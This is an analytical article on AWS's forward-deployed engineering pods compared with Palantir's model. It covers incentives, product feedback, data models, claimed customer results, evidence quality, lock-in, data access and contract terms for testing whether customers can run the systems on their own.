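| What remains afterwards | Software under contract, often with Palantir's engineers still around | A working system, a knowledge graph, documents and trained staff | Altered |

AWS's engineers may travel more than Palantir's do now, since one AWS job advertisement asks for travel 30% to 50% of the time. Rashid told CBINEWS that some customers insist on having the team on site, while others accept a remote team. Commonwealth Bank of Australia worried that everyday work would distract its engineers, so it suggested that both sides send people to Seattle, AWS's home city, for three weeks of uninterrupted building. The bank's engineers would probably get more done there, but AWS's engineers would lose the main benefit Palantir got from being on site, because they couldn't watch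 the customer's staff do tasks such as looking up a timber supplier's missing order number.

Responsibility for outcomes is harder to check. AWS's job advertisement says its engineers "own outcomes end-to-end", from the prototype to use across a large company. Fourth Age, a consulting firm that works with Palantir's software, also names this responsibility as the first mark of a forward-deployed engineer. In *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, it writes that most vendors aim to sell subscriptions or hours, while Palantir's engineers aimed to solve the problem by whatever means it took. AWS's fixed prices also suggest that it takes responsibility for outcomes, although it has not said which kind of outcome determines those prices.

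In AWS's version of the model, several groups share the work that Palantir gave to its Echoes. *The Difference Between a Forward Deployed Engineer and a Consultant*, an essay by shivanathd that draws on Bob McGrew's account of Palantir, explains that Echoes often came from the customer's field, such as the military or healthcare, and decided which problem was worth solving. Without them, the engineers might build impressive software that nobody at the customer needed. Rashid says AWS's teams include strategists and people who can connect technology with business, so AWS has some version of the role. But he also told Haranas that partners bring "existing relationships, industry depth and operational reach", which is close to a description of an Echo. In December, AWS's marketing chief told reporters, including Millward, that partners were in demand for changing how customers' businesses work.

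Palantir's Echo and Delta had the same employer and worked on the same project, but AWS and a partner could have conflicting interests. If a partner's insurance expert and an AWS engineer disagree about which claims process to automate, the partner may prefer the process that would bring it more work later. However, a partner that has served an insurer for ten years may know things that a newly arrived Echo would take months to learn.

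Pricing also gives the two companies different incentives. Palantir usually paid for the pilot and recovered the money by selling software. It sells a financial operations module in the AWS marketplace as a 12-month licence for up to 50 users, according to AWS's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (FedRAMP)* listing. A customer with that licence pays the same however often its staff use the module, so Palantir finds out what they thought of it when the licence comes up for renewal. AWS finds out within weeks, because its computing revenue from an agent stops when people stop using it.

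### Weeks instead of months

Palantir had good reasons to stay for a long time. Its early teams could spend most of a pilot negotiating for data, and some accounts lost money until Palantir's people had been on site for a year or more. Long stays also let engineers see events that happen rarely. For example, a pod might build the invoice agent for the building-supplies company in March and leave in April. In January the suppliers send their annual rebates as credit notes, which look much like invoices. If the pod took its test cases only from February, the agent may pay a supplier that owes the company money. With test cases from the whole previous year, the pod should have caught the problem before it left.

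A team that stays for a year also learns about the customer's second and third problems, which people rarely mention to someone who is about to leave. Airbus first wanted help building more A350s and later built a whole data platform with Palantir.

AWS has several answers to this. Its engineers work with agents that write code much faster than a Delta could in 2015, and it doesn't rule out longer stays. Rashid describes "successive" 45-day sprints, after which the customer can expand the work, and three in a row would last about four and a half months. But AWS doesn't seem to have promised that the same people would come back. That would matter a lot, because a new pod could read the old one's documents but would have to win the clerk's trust again.

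Palantir has moved in the same direction, with bootcamps that produce a first working process within days, so the gap between AWS and Palantir is much smaller than it would have been ten years ago. The remaining difference is that AWS designs each project so that it can leave, whereas Palantir historically treated a finished project as a reason to look for another one nearby.

Short stays also leave little time for a slow start. Rashid says customers get excited about having AWS's engineers, then realise they aren't ready because they still have to sort out their processes and secure access to their systems. A team that stays for a year can recover from losing a month this way, but a pod would have only about two weeks left.

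### A product to invent, and hundreds to sell

Ganesh (2026), in *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler*, recalls that around 2013 the product Palantir's engineers were supposed to install did not yet exist. He explains how field engineers turned specific problems, including a failed storage system and a dashboard that requested far too much data, into tools that other customers could use. According to TBPN Digest's *Palantir's chief architect Akshay Krishnaswamy on forward-deployed engineering and AI* (2025), Palantir still starts product development from work in the field. It expects field engineers to work on changes with product teams overnight and to ship new versions within days.

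AWS can't treat most of its products this way. It sells hundreds of services, and many businesses depend on its databases and storage. If a pod needs a database to behave differently within days, the database team has to consider everyone who relies on its current behavior. The pod will usually write its own code to work around the problem instead.

*Forward Deployed Engineering 101* (Bai, 2026) argues that the economics of the practice depend on shared "primitives", basic building blocks that engineers can reuse, and on a clear boundary between work for one customer and work on the product. Bai worked at Palantir and is now at Anthropic. AWS has had such building blocks for years, including storage, databases and access controls, while Palantir's engineers had to make many of their own. But no engineer knows all of AWS's services, so Rashid's solution is to train people in the 20% of the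 expertise that meets 80% of most customers' needs.

AWS has less reason than Palantir did to learn from its customers, because it can already do most of what they want. Palantir had to turn its field work into general products because it would otherwise have had little to sell. AWS would still earn money from the computing its pods bring in, even if it ignored everything they learned.

The field work is most likely to matter for AWS's newer products. AWS Context, which builds the semantic layer, was still in preview when the first pods went out. Few customers depended on it, so the product team could change it quickly, and nearly every pod was supposed to use it. If three pods found that it confused suppliers with customers, AWS could fix it for everybody and would have a strong reason to. This would be much like how Foundry grew, though it would involve only a small part of what AWS sells.

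### Where the data model sits

Palantir's ontology is part of its software, while AWS puts its semantic layer in the customer's own AWS account. Both may sit in the same data centre, because Palantir's platform can also run on AWS. A customer has to keep paying Palantir for the software that makes the ontology work, and loses that software if it leaves, even if it gets all its data back. An AWS customer can keep running the semantic layer without AWS's engineers, but it still pays for AWS's computers and software.

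The contents differ too, at least as the companies describe them. Krishnaswamy says the ontology combines a company's data with its compliance rules and business logic, and that the insurer AIG and the hospital group Cleveland Clinic use it to react faster to disruptions. The ontology also includes the actions people may take, such as a ward manager reserving a bed. Amazon describes its semantic layer mainly as something agents "reason over", with rules about who may see what. An invoice agent would use the graph to look up which supplier sent a bill, but its permission to pay that supplier would presumably come from somewhere else, such as AWS's identity controls or the code the pod writes. Both designs can produce the same result, but in Amazon's the pod has to keep the graph and the permissions consistent.

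Keeping the graph in the customer's account may also limit what AWS learns from each project. Amazon promises that customer data never leaves the customer's control, which insurers and banks will want. It also says that "each customer project compounds intelligence for their next". Read literally, this means that what a pod learns at the NFL helps the NFL's next project, but not necessarily a project at Ricoh, a Japanese office equipment maker that is also an early customer. AWS's engineers can use their experience to solve similar problems faster for other customers, but good consultants do that too.

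### Tests of a real programme

People who learned the job at Palantir tend to define it more strictly than employers generally do. Shilpa Balaji, who led Palantir's recruitment of FDEs, told First Round Review that understanding a customer and configuring a product for it "is important, but that's not forward deployed engineering". AWS's published work meets this standard. Its team on the NFL's fantasy assistant wrote a dictionary of statistics and redesigned the agent's tools, which goes well beyond configuration. A pod that mostly installed AWS Context would less clearly meet the standard.

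shivanathd proposes four questions for a buyer:

1. Is the problem among the customer's top five priorities?
2. Does the contract fit this kind of work, with real commitments on access, response times and who is responsible for the outcome?
3. Can one customer's solution become a product feature, or does each project start from nothing?
4. Is the vendor's platform complicated enough to need embedded engineers?

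AWS easily passes the fourth test because it has so many services. Its fixed prices and embedded engineers suggest that it passes the second, but the contracts are private. Results on the first must vary. Cox Automotive had put 20 AI systems into production by December 2025, and they could hardly all have addressed its chief executive's top five concerns unless several served the same one. That test may be too strict anyway, since a modest agent that saves money every week is worth having.

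The third question is the most important, and Ray Wang makes the same point when he complains about "fake FDEs." The answer determines whether the hundredth customer costs the vendor less than the first. But almost any services firm could pass on a technicality, because almost all of them reuse code. A better test would be whether a customer that never hires a pod benefits from what the pods learn. Palantir passes, because companies that licensed Foundry got tools that Deltas had first built for other customers.

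The way AWS organised the unit suggests that lessons from customer work reach its product teams. Many of the unit's engineers also build AWS's AI services, and Brian Mitchell of AWS told Constellation Research that the unit is an extension of core engineering. Engineers who return to a product team would probably bring some lessons with them. There is less evidence against this, but it is more specific. In its advertisement, AWS asks engineers to create reusable patterns that "scale the entire FDE practice", which would help other pods rather than other customers. Julia Chen of AWS also told Haranas that when a partner leads the project, the partner owns the reusable harness, so AWS's product teams may see little of it.

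AWS doesn't appear to have named a feature that began with a pod. Salesforce has named a product that began this way. It says its early FDE customers asked for more ways to measure how well their agents were working, the engineers passed this on, and the company built a set of monitoring tools called Agentforce Observability. Only the vendor vouches for that origin, but anyone can see that the product exists. Five months is too soon to hold the lack of an example against AWS, given that Palantir launched Foundry nine years after Sankar says he coined the job title. If AWS still can't name such a feature after two or three years, it will be fair to conclude that its pods are a service.

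The people who propose these tests stand to gain from strict ones modelled on Palantir, because Balaji and Bai both learned the job there and Fourth Age sells services around Palantir's software. Fourth Age admits that it calls its own consultants FDEs "by default". Palantir might have struggled with some of these tests in its early years, when its engineers had built far more for individual customers than for its customers as a whole.

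### Is it consulting under a new name?

Sceptics doubt that the role is new. The consulting firm McKinsey published an explainer on FDEs in 2026. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, says McKinsey admits there that the job title may be a buzzword for work consultants have long offered. McKinsey considers the line between an FDE and a consultant still blurry, and one of its leaders thinks the two roles are merging. McKinsey has an interest in this view, because its own consultants can claim the work if the roles are merging.

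Others with less at stake have said similar things. The analyst firm TBR says in *Forward-deployed Engineers* that FDEs are "in many respects" no different from the cloud architects, solution engineers and consultants whom vendors have sent to customers for years. It sees the new name as a sign that vendors have become more anxious to influence how companies adopt AI. Forrester says the idea "read as a consulting rebrand with better vocabulary" before four technology companies committed about $9 billion to it.

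Palantir is open to the same accusation. Hollands approvingly calls the job title Palantir introduced in 2011 "title arbitrage", because the engineers who received it were more valuable than their status suggested and the new title helped raise that status. So a new title can be partly marketing and still change the job, if it attracts better engineers and gives them more freedom.

AWS replies that consultants assess, recommend and then treat each project as separate, while its engineers build systems and leave the customer able to build more. It also points out that it doesn't bill by the hour. These points clearly distinguish AWS from a consultant who delivers a slide presentation, but much less from a systems integrator, which also builds systems and can agree to a fixed price. Fourth Age's defence of the role has a similar weakness, because it contrasts FDEs with IT consultants who merely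 follow somebody else's plan, and good IT consultants have always done more than that.

AWS seems aware that partners could easily put the FDE label on their old work. Borno says AWS trains them to make sure they adopt "an FDE motion versus the same old business model". Chen concedes that "What is an FDE?" is still "a big question", and offers AWS's new credential for partners as an answer. But none of the requirements AWS has announced for the credential involves feeding field work back into a product, so a capable integrator could meet them all without changing anybody's product.

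AWS also gave some of its existing work a new title. The title fits fairly well, because the Innovation Center was already embedding engineers who wrote production code.

A related charge is that FDEs are sales engineers. AWS profits when a customer's agents use more computing, and a pod could easily build something wasteful. Rashid says he expects teams to consider cost when they design a system, for example by choosing a cheaper model or storing answers to common questions. He also says heavy spending on models is acceptable as long as revenue is growing, though his employer sells access to those models and so benefits from the spending. The NFL project is better evidence against the charge, because AWS's engineers there cut the assistant's use of the model at AWS's own expense, a saving that ordinary sales staff would have had little reason to look for.

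## What have customers gained, and what do they risk?

A customer that takes on a pod wants a useful agent that its own staff can keep running. AWS and its customers have published a fair number of results, but nearly all come from companies that benefit from looking successful. The most detailed results describe work that began before the new unit existed.

### What the figures measure

Some of the best figures come from Cox Automotive. AWS's *How Cox Automotive launched AI agents at scale using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes FleetMate, a system that prepares estimates for complex repairs to fleet vehicles. FleetMate cut the time for an estimate from 8–48 hours to 30 minutes. AWS doesn't say how many estimates it timed or whether they were as accurate as before. Its other figures for Cox are weaker. Consumers replied to messages from car dealers more than three times as often, but only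 in a small pilot, and a saving of 17,000 working hours is a projection.

AWS says Cox has 17 of these systems in production, while another account from December 2025 gives 20. ZenML's *Scaling AI agents to production*, a summary of a talk by Cox and AWS staff, mentions three products in "production beta", which normally means a company is still testing them with real users. The talk may have covered only part of Cox's work. Still, a buyer who is told a system is "in production" should ask how many people use it each day.

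The figures for Ricoh, which processes healthcare documents for other organisations, include a baseline. Each new customer used to need 40 to 60 hours of custom engineering and took four to six weeks to set up. Setup now takes two to three days, according to ZenML's *Scalable Intelligent Document Processing with Multi-Tenant Serverless Architecture* (2026). Jacobson and Fulek, in *How Ricoh built a scalable intelligent document processing solution on AWS*, also report a forecast sevenfold increase in capacity. Both work for Ricoh and built the system on a ready-made AWS tool, so the tool may have contributed more to these gains than any visiting engineer.

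Motorway, a British online car marketplace, built a search agent for dealers with an AWS prototyping team. According to ZenML's *Production Evaluation Pipeline for AI-Powered Dealer Stock Search Agent*, the share of queries with wrong results fell from one in eight to one in fifty, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 82% to 96%. These figures seem to compare two versions of the same agent, so they mainly show the value of testing. Dealers would care more about how the agent compares with their old way of searching, but AWS's *Evaluating AI Agents*, which Motorway co-wrote, claims only that the agent replaces "hours of manual filtering".

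The National Football League's fantasy assistant answered 10,000 questions in its first month without a reported incident, according to Kazuya's transcript. That is about 330 a day, which is modest for a league with millions of fans, though only premium subscribers can use the assistant. In testing, the league's analysts approved 90% of its answers. Mike Band of the NFL described an approved answer as one that an expert would agree "passes the smell test". A stricter test would compare the points scored by the assistant's recommended players with those scored by the players most fans chose.

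Southwest Airlines' figures mostly measure adoption. Two weeks before the unit's launch, Amazon (2026) announced that more than 2,700 of the airline's developers use Kiro, an AWS coding tool, and that they can automate tasks "in minutes that used to take hours". Amazon doesn't name the tasks.

Amazon also listed the National Basketball Association and the Allen Institute, a research organisation, as customers of the new unit, but its launch statement gave no results for either. The Allen Institute does use the phrase "from months to hours", but to describe what it hopes agents from another company, Anthropic, will do (Kim, 2026, *partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research and help cure disease*). If research there speeds up, AWS and Anthropic could both claim the credit.

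### Lyft's 87%

Several companies already share the credit for faster customer support at Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Amazon says the Innovation Center helped Lyft resolve driver support issues "87% faster". The figure dates back to February 2025, when *Ride-hailing platform Lyft ties up with Anthropic for AI-powered customer care* (Reuters, 2025) reported that an assistant running Anthropic's Claude on AWS had cut Lyft's average resolution time by 87%. Anthropic cited the figure as evidence that its work with Lyft was working. In December, Lyft (2025) gave the same figure for an "intent agent" it had built with the Innovation Center.

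Both suppliers may well have helped. But the percentage is very unlikely to have stayed exactly the same after ten more months of work, so Lyft was probably repeating its old figure.

In its announcements, Lyft doesn't give the earlier average or say which requests the new one includes. This could matter a great deal because, as Lyft explained when it introduced the tool, the assistant handles the most common problems and passes others to people. Suppose a support desk gets 70 simple requests that take 20 minutes each and 30 hard ones that take two hours each. The average is 50 minutes. An assistant then handles the simple requests in six and a half minutes each, while the hard ones still take two hours. Comparing the assistant's time with the old average gives a reduction of 87%, but simple requests take only about two-thirds less time, and the average over all 100 requests has fallen by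 only 19%. People outside Lyft can't tell whether it calculated its figure properly.

The evidence from AWS's rivals is similar. Before-and-after times are available for Ode's client LogicGate, but Microsoft says only that its work at the London Stock Exchange Group had "meaningful impact".

The table grades the main results. "Fair" means somebody has published a clear before-and-after figure. No result deserves a higher grade, which would require an independent measurement and a comparison with similar customers who had no forward-deployed engineers.

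| Customer and vendor | Who reported the result | Baseline | Can the customer run it without the vendor's engineers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox Automotive, AWS | AWS, with Cox | 8–48 hours per estimate | Probably; Cox's own teams build new agents | Fair |
| Ricoh, AWS | Jacobson and Fulek, of Ricoh | 4–6 weeks per new customer | Unclear | Fair |
| Motorway, AWS | Motorway and AWS | One wrong result in eight | Unclear | Fair |
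| LogicGate, Ode | Le Fil IA, a news site | 120 days per new customer | Unclear, though it owns the agent | Fair |
| NFL, AWS | The NFL and AWS | None | Unclear | Weak |
| Southwest, AWS | Amazon and Southwest | "Hours", for unnamed tasks | Its own developers use the tools | Weak |
| Lyft, AWS and Anthropic | Lyft and both suppliers | Not stated | Unclear; the collaboration continues | Weak |
| London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft | Microsoft | None | Unclear | No figure |

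### A test of whether pods help

Even the fair results can't show that embedded engineers caused the gains. Companies publicise the projects that went well. By AWS's count, more than a quarter of the Innovation Center's projects in 2025 did not reach production, and those customers rarely appear in case studies. Models also improved quickly during these projects, and some customers would probably have done well anyway. AWS says that Cox had "world-class AI talent" before its project began.

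AWS could run a much better test, because it has more requests than engineers and so has to make some customers wait. Suppose 120 customers have suitable projects, and each one chooses a process and measures how well it works now. AWS then chooses 60 at random to get a pod immediately. The other 60 get the same software, credits and training but wait six months for their pod. Suppose that after six months 44 of the first 60 customers and 30 of the second 60 have an agent in production, with customers that gave up still counted in each 60. The pods would have raised the success rate from 50% to 73%, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 40 percentage points.

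Customers in the second group may do very little while they wait, which would make the pods look better than they are. AWS could therefore add a third group and give each customer in it as much money as a pod costs, to spend on any firm it likes or on its own staff. Buyers would learn most from this group because they have to choose between AWS's engineers and somebody else's.

A large customer could do something similar by itself. Cox, for example, had 57 ideas for agents and could have drawn lots to decide which projects got outside engineers.

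### Leaving a vendor: the New York police and Palantir

A customer may find out how much it depends on a vendor only when it tries to leave. The New York Police Department (NYPD) tried to leave Palantir in 2017, according to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*, which relied largely on anonymous sources and internal emails. The department had used Palantir since at least 2012 to find connections among arrest records, licence-plate readings, parking tickets and other data, and by 2015 it was paying $3.5 million a year. It then built a replacement called Cobalt from IBM products and its own software, and planned to switch at the start of July 2017.

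The two sides argued about the analysis that Palantir's software had produced from the raw records, not the records themselves. In February the department asked for a copy of the analysis and a translation key so that Cobalt could use it. Palantir supplied a file in May but no key, saying a key would expose its intellectual property. The police then asked Palantir to translate the analysis itself. In June they received a file they could read, but found in it only the records they had put in.

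Palantir told BuzzFeed News that customers can always get their data and analysis "in an open and nonproprietary format". The police could still view the old analysis in Palantir's software because their licence was permanent. But they would have had to switch between two systems while working on a case, and would have lost support and upgrades for one of them.

The NYPD's contract with Palantir was not public, so Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency* looked at the company's contract with the city's Department of Finance, under which Palantir "retains all rights" to its products and documentation. That wording doesn't settle who owns a connection that the software found in the police's own records, and a customer should resolve that question before it cancels.

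BuzzFeed News reported that Palantir had only a "skeletal staff" on the NYPD account in those years, so the trouble came more from the software than from reliance on embedded engineers. Even perfect training from a pod could leave a customer's staff with the same problem.

### Ties to one cloud

An AWS customer would start from a better position than the NYPD did, because the knowledge graph sits in the customer's own account and AWS saves key parts of it in an open format. But the file Palantir delivered in May shows that having the data isn't enough. Although another company's software can open the graph's tables, somebody still has to explain what each row means, for example that a certain timber supplier never gives order numbers.

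The agents themselves are harder to move. Cox relies on AWS's AgentCore to run its agents, remember past conversations, control permissions and record what the agents did. It would have to replace all four functions if it moved to another cloud. AWS says the NFL's off-season product, NFL IQ, keeps its dashboards, data and assistant together in Amazon Quick. The league's fantasy assistant should be easier to move because AWS's engineers built it with an open-source framework and connected the agent to separate data-fetching code through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

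Customers can also choose a semantic layer from another company. AWS has published instructions for using one from Stardog, which would presumably be easier to move elsewhere. Even with Stardog's layer, AWS suggests running the agent on AgentCore because it combines login, hosting and the agent's credentials in one service. Having these in one place is a good reason to use AgentCore, but it also makes AgentCore harder to leave.

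Moving an agent off AWS can take years to pay for itself. Suppose an agent uses $60,000 of computing a year, and another cloud would charge 15% less. Moving would save $9,000 a year. If two engineers who cost $400,000 a year each need two months to rebuild and test the agent, the move costs about $133,000 and takes almost 15 years to pay for itself. If AI coding tools cut the work to two weeks, the move costs about $31,000 and pays for itself in about three and a half years. Better coding tools may therefore reduce lock-in more than anything AWS promises.

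Southwest plans to run entirely on AWS by 2028, a bigger commitment than most have made. An AWS outage has already affected US airlines, some more than others, according to Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines*. An airline's own data centres can fail too, but an airline that puts everything on one cloud needs a way to keep operating when that cloud is down, and should practise using it.

### Advice from a company that sells computing

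In *Embedded AI engineers are here*, Goldstuck (2026) calls the AWS programme "a powerful route to cloud revenue" because the finished systems will probably use AWS's computing, storage and databases. AWS's fixed project price doesn't cover the computing bill that follows, and credits can hide that bill for a while. If AWS gives a customer $100,000 in credits and the agent costs $10,000 a month to run, the customer starts paying after ten months, long after the pod has left.

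The engineers saved money on the NFL project, including a 45% cut in costs from storing and reusing the results of the largest data requests. But we can't infer much from those savings about whether the engineers would recommend another cloud, or a simple program without AI.

Customers have usually chosen their cloud and model before a pod arrives, Bushman of World Wide Technology told Haranas, so the pod is unlikely to advise on either. Customers who want independent advice on those choices have to get it earlier, from a firm that AWS doesn't pay. That excludes many AWS partners, because AWS rewards them for bringing in business.

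### Outsiders and sensitive records

According to AWS's job advertisement, its engineers "design, build, deploy, and run" production systems with the customer's staff. They often need to see real records to do this. Amazon offers hardware-based isolation, which keeps one customer's computing apart from another's, and end-to-end encryption, which makes data unreadable to anyone who intercepts it. Neither protects the customer from a careless engineer with a valid password. To guard against that, the customer needs separate accounts for each engineer, narrow permissions and a log that its own security staff read. It also has to check the agents, because they keep their permissions after the engineers leave.

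Some people object to an outside company's involvement however secure its systems are. A patient may not want a military contractor's software to process her notes, for example, even if they are encrypted. New York City's public hospitals had paid Palantir almost $4 million since 2023 for software that helped with billing, partly by automatically scanning patients' notes. Activists protested, and The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the contract was coming to an end.

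A partner can also take valuable knowledge without taking any records. A partner that leads a project keeps the harness it builds there, including its models of the customer's field. It could, for example, learn which exceptions the building-supplies company makes for its best suppliers, then use that knowledge at a competitor. Amazon's promise that customer data stays under the customer's control doesn't clearly cover this. Microsoft goes a little further in its own programme, promising not to use customers' data or intellectual property to train models in ways that "commoditize" the customers' advantages, but it still has some room to decide which uses do that.

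### Testing self-sufficiency before the last payment

AWS promises that customers will be able to run their systems on their own, but the customer employees it trains could quit. Someone who has just learned to put agents into production can expect attractive job offers, given what forward-deployed engineers earn. Nobody can tell from a runbook whether the remaining staff could fix the agent if it failed.

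TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an opinion piece by Mahesh Kumar of the data company Acceldata, recommends judging projects partly by sustained adoption and customer self-sufficiency. A buyer can write both into the contract. For the invoice agent, the terms might be these:

1. Before the pod arrives, the company records for a month how long invoices take and how many go wrong. Both sides agree on the figures.
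2. The company owns the graph, the agent's instructions, the test cases and anything else that the system derives from its records. It also gets a permanent right to use any partner's tools that the agent needs.
3. AWS's engineers lose their access on day 45. Over the next 30 days, the company's staff have to add a supplier with an unusual rule, find a fault that the pod has planted, and switch to another model and rerun the 200 test invoices.
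4. An outside engineer exports everything, with an explanation of what each field means, and gets one part of the agent working on another cloud within two weeks.
5. AWS states the running cost per invoice without credits, and agrees to redesign the agent at its own expense if the cost exceeds a limit.
6. The company withholds 20% of the fee until its staff have passed these tests and the agent has handled an agreed share of invoices for 90 days after the engineers leave.

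At the earlier example's price of $384,000, the company would hold back about $77,000. AWS would reasonably want something in return, because a customer could fail the tests by never giving its staff time to learn. The contract should therefore list the employees who will take over and the hours they will spend with the pod each week. AWS may also charge more for accepting the risk.

A smaller customer may not be able to negotiate all this, and the test on another cloud could cost more than it is worth for a single agent. But the customer can still ask the pod to stay away for a week in the middle of the project. If the agent breaks that week and none of the customer's staff can fix it, the engineers will have a few weeks left to teach them.
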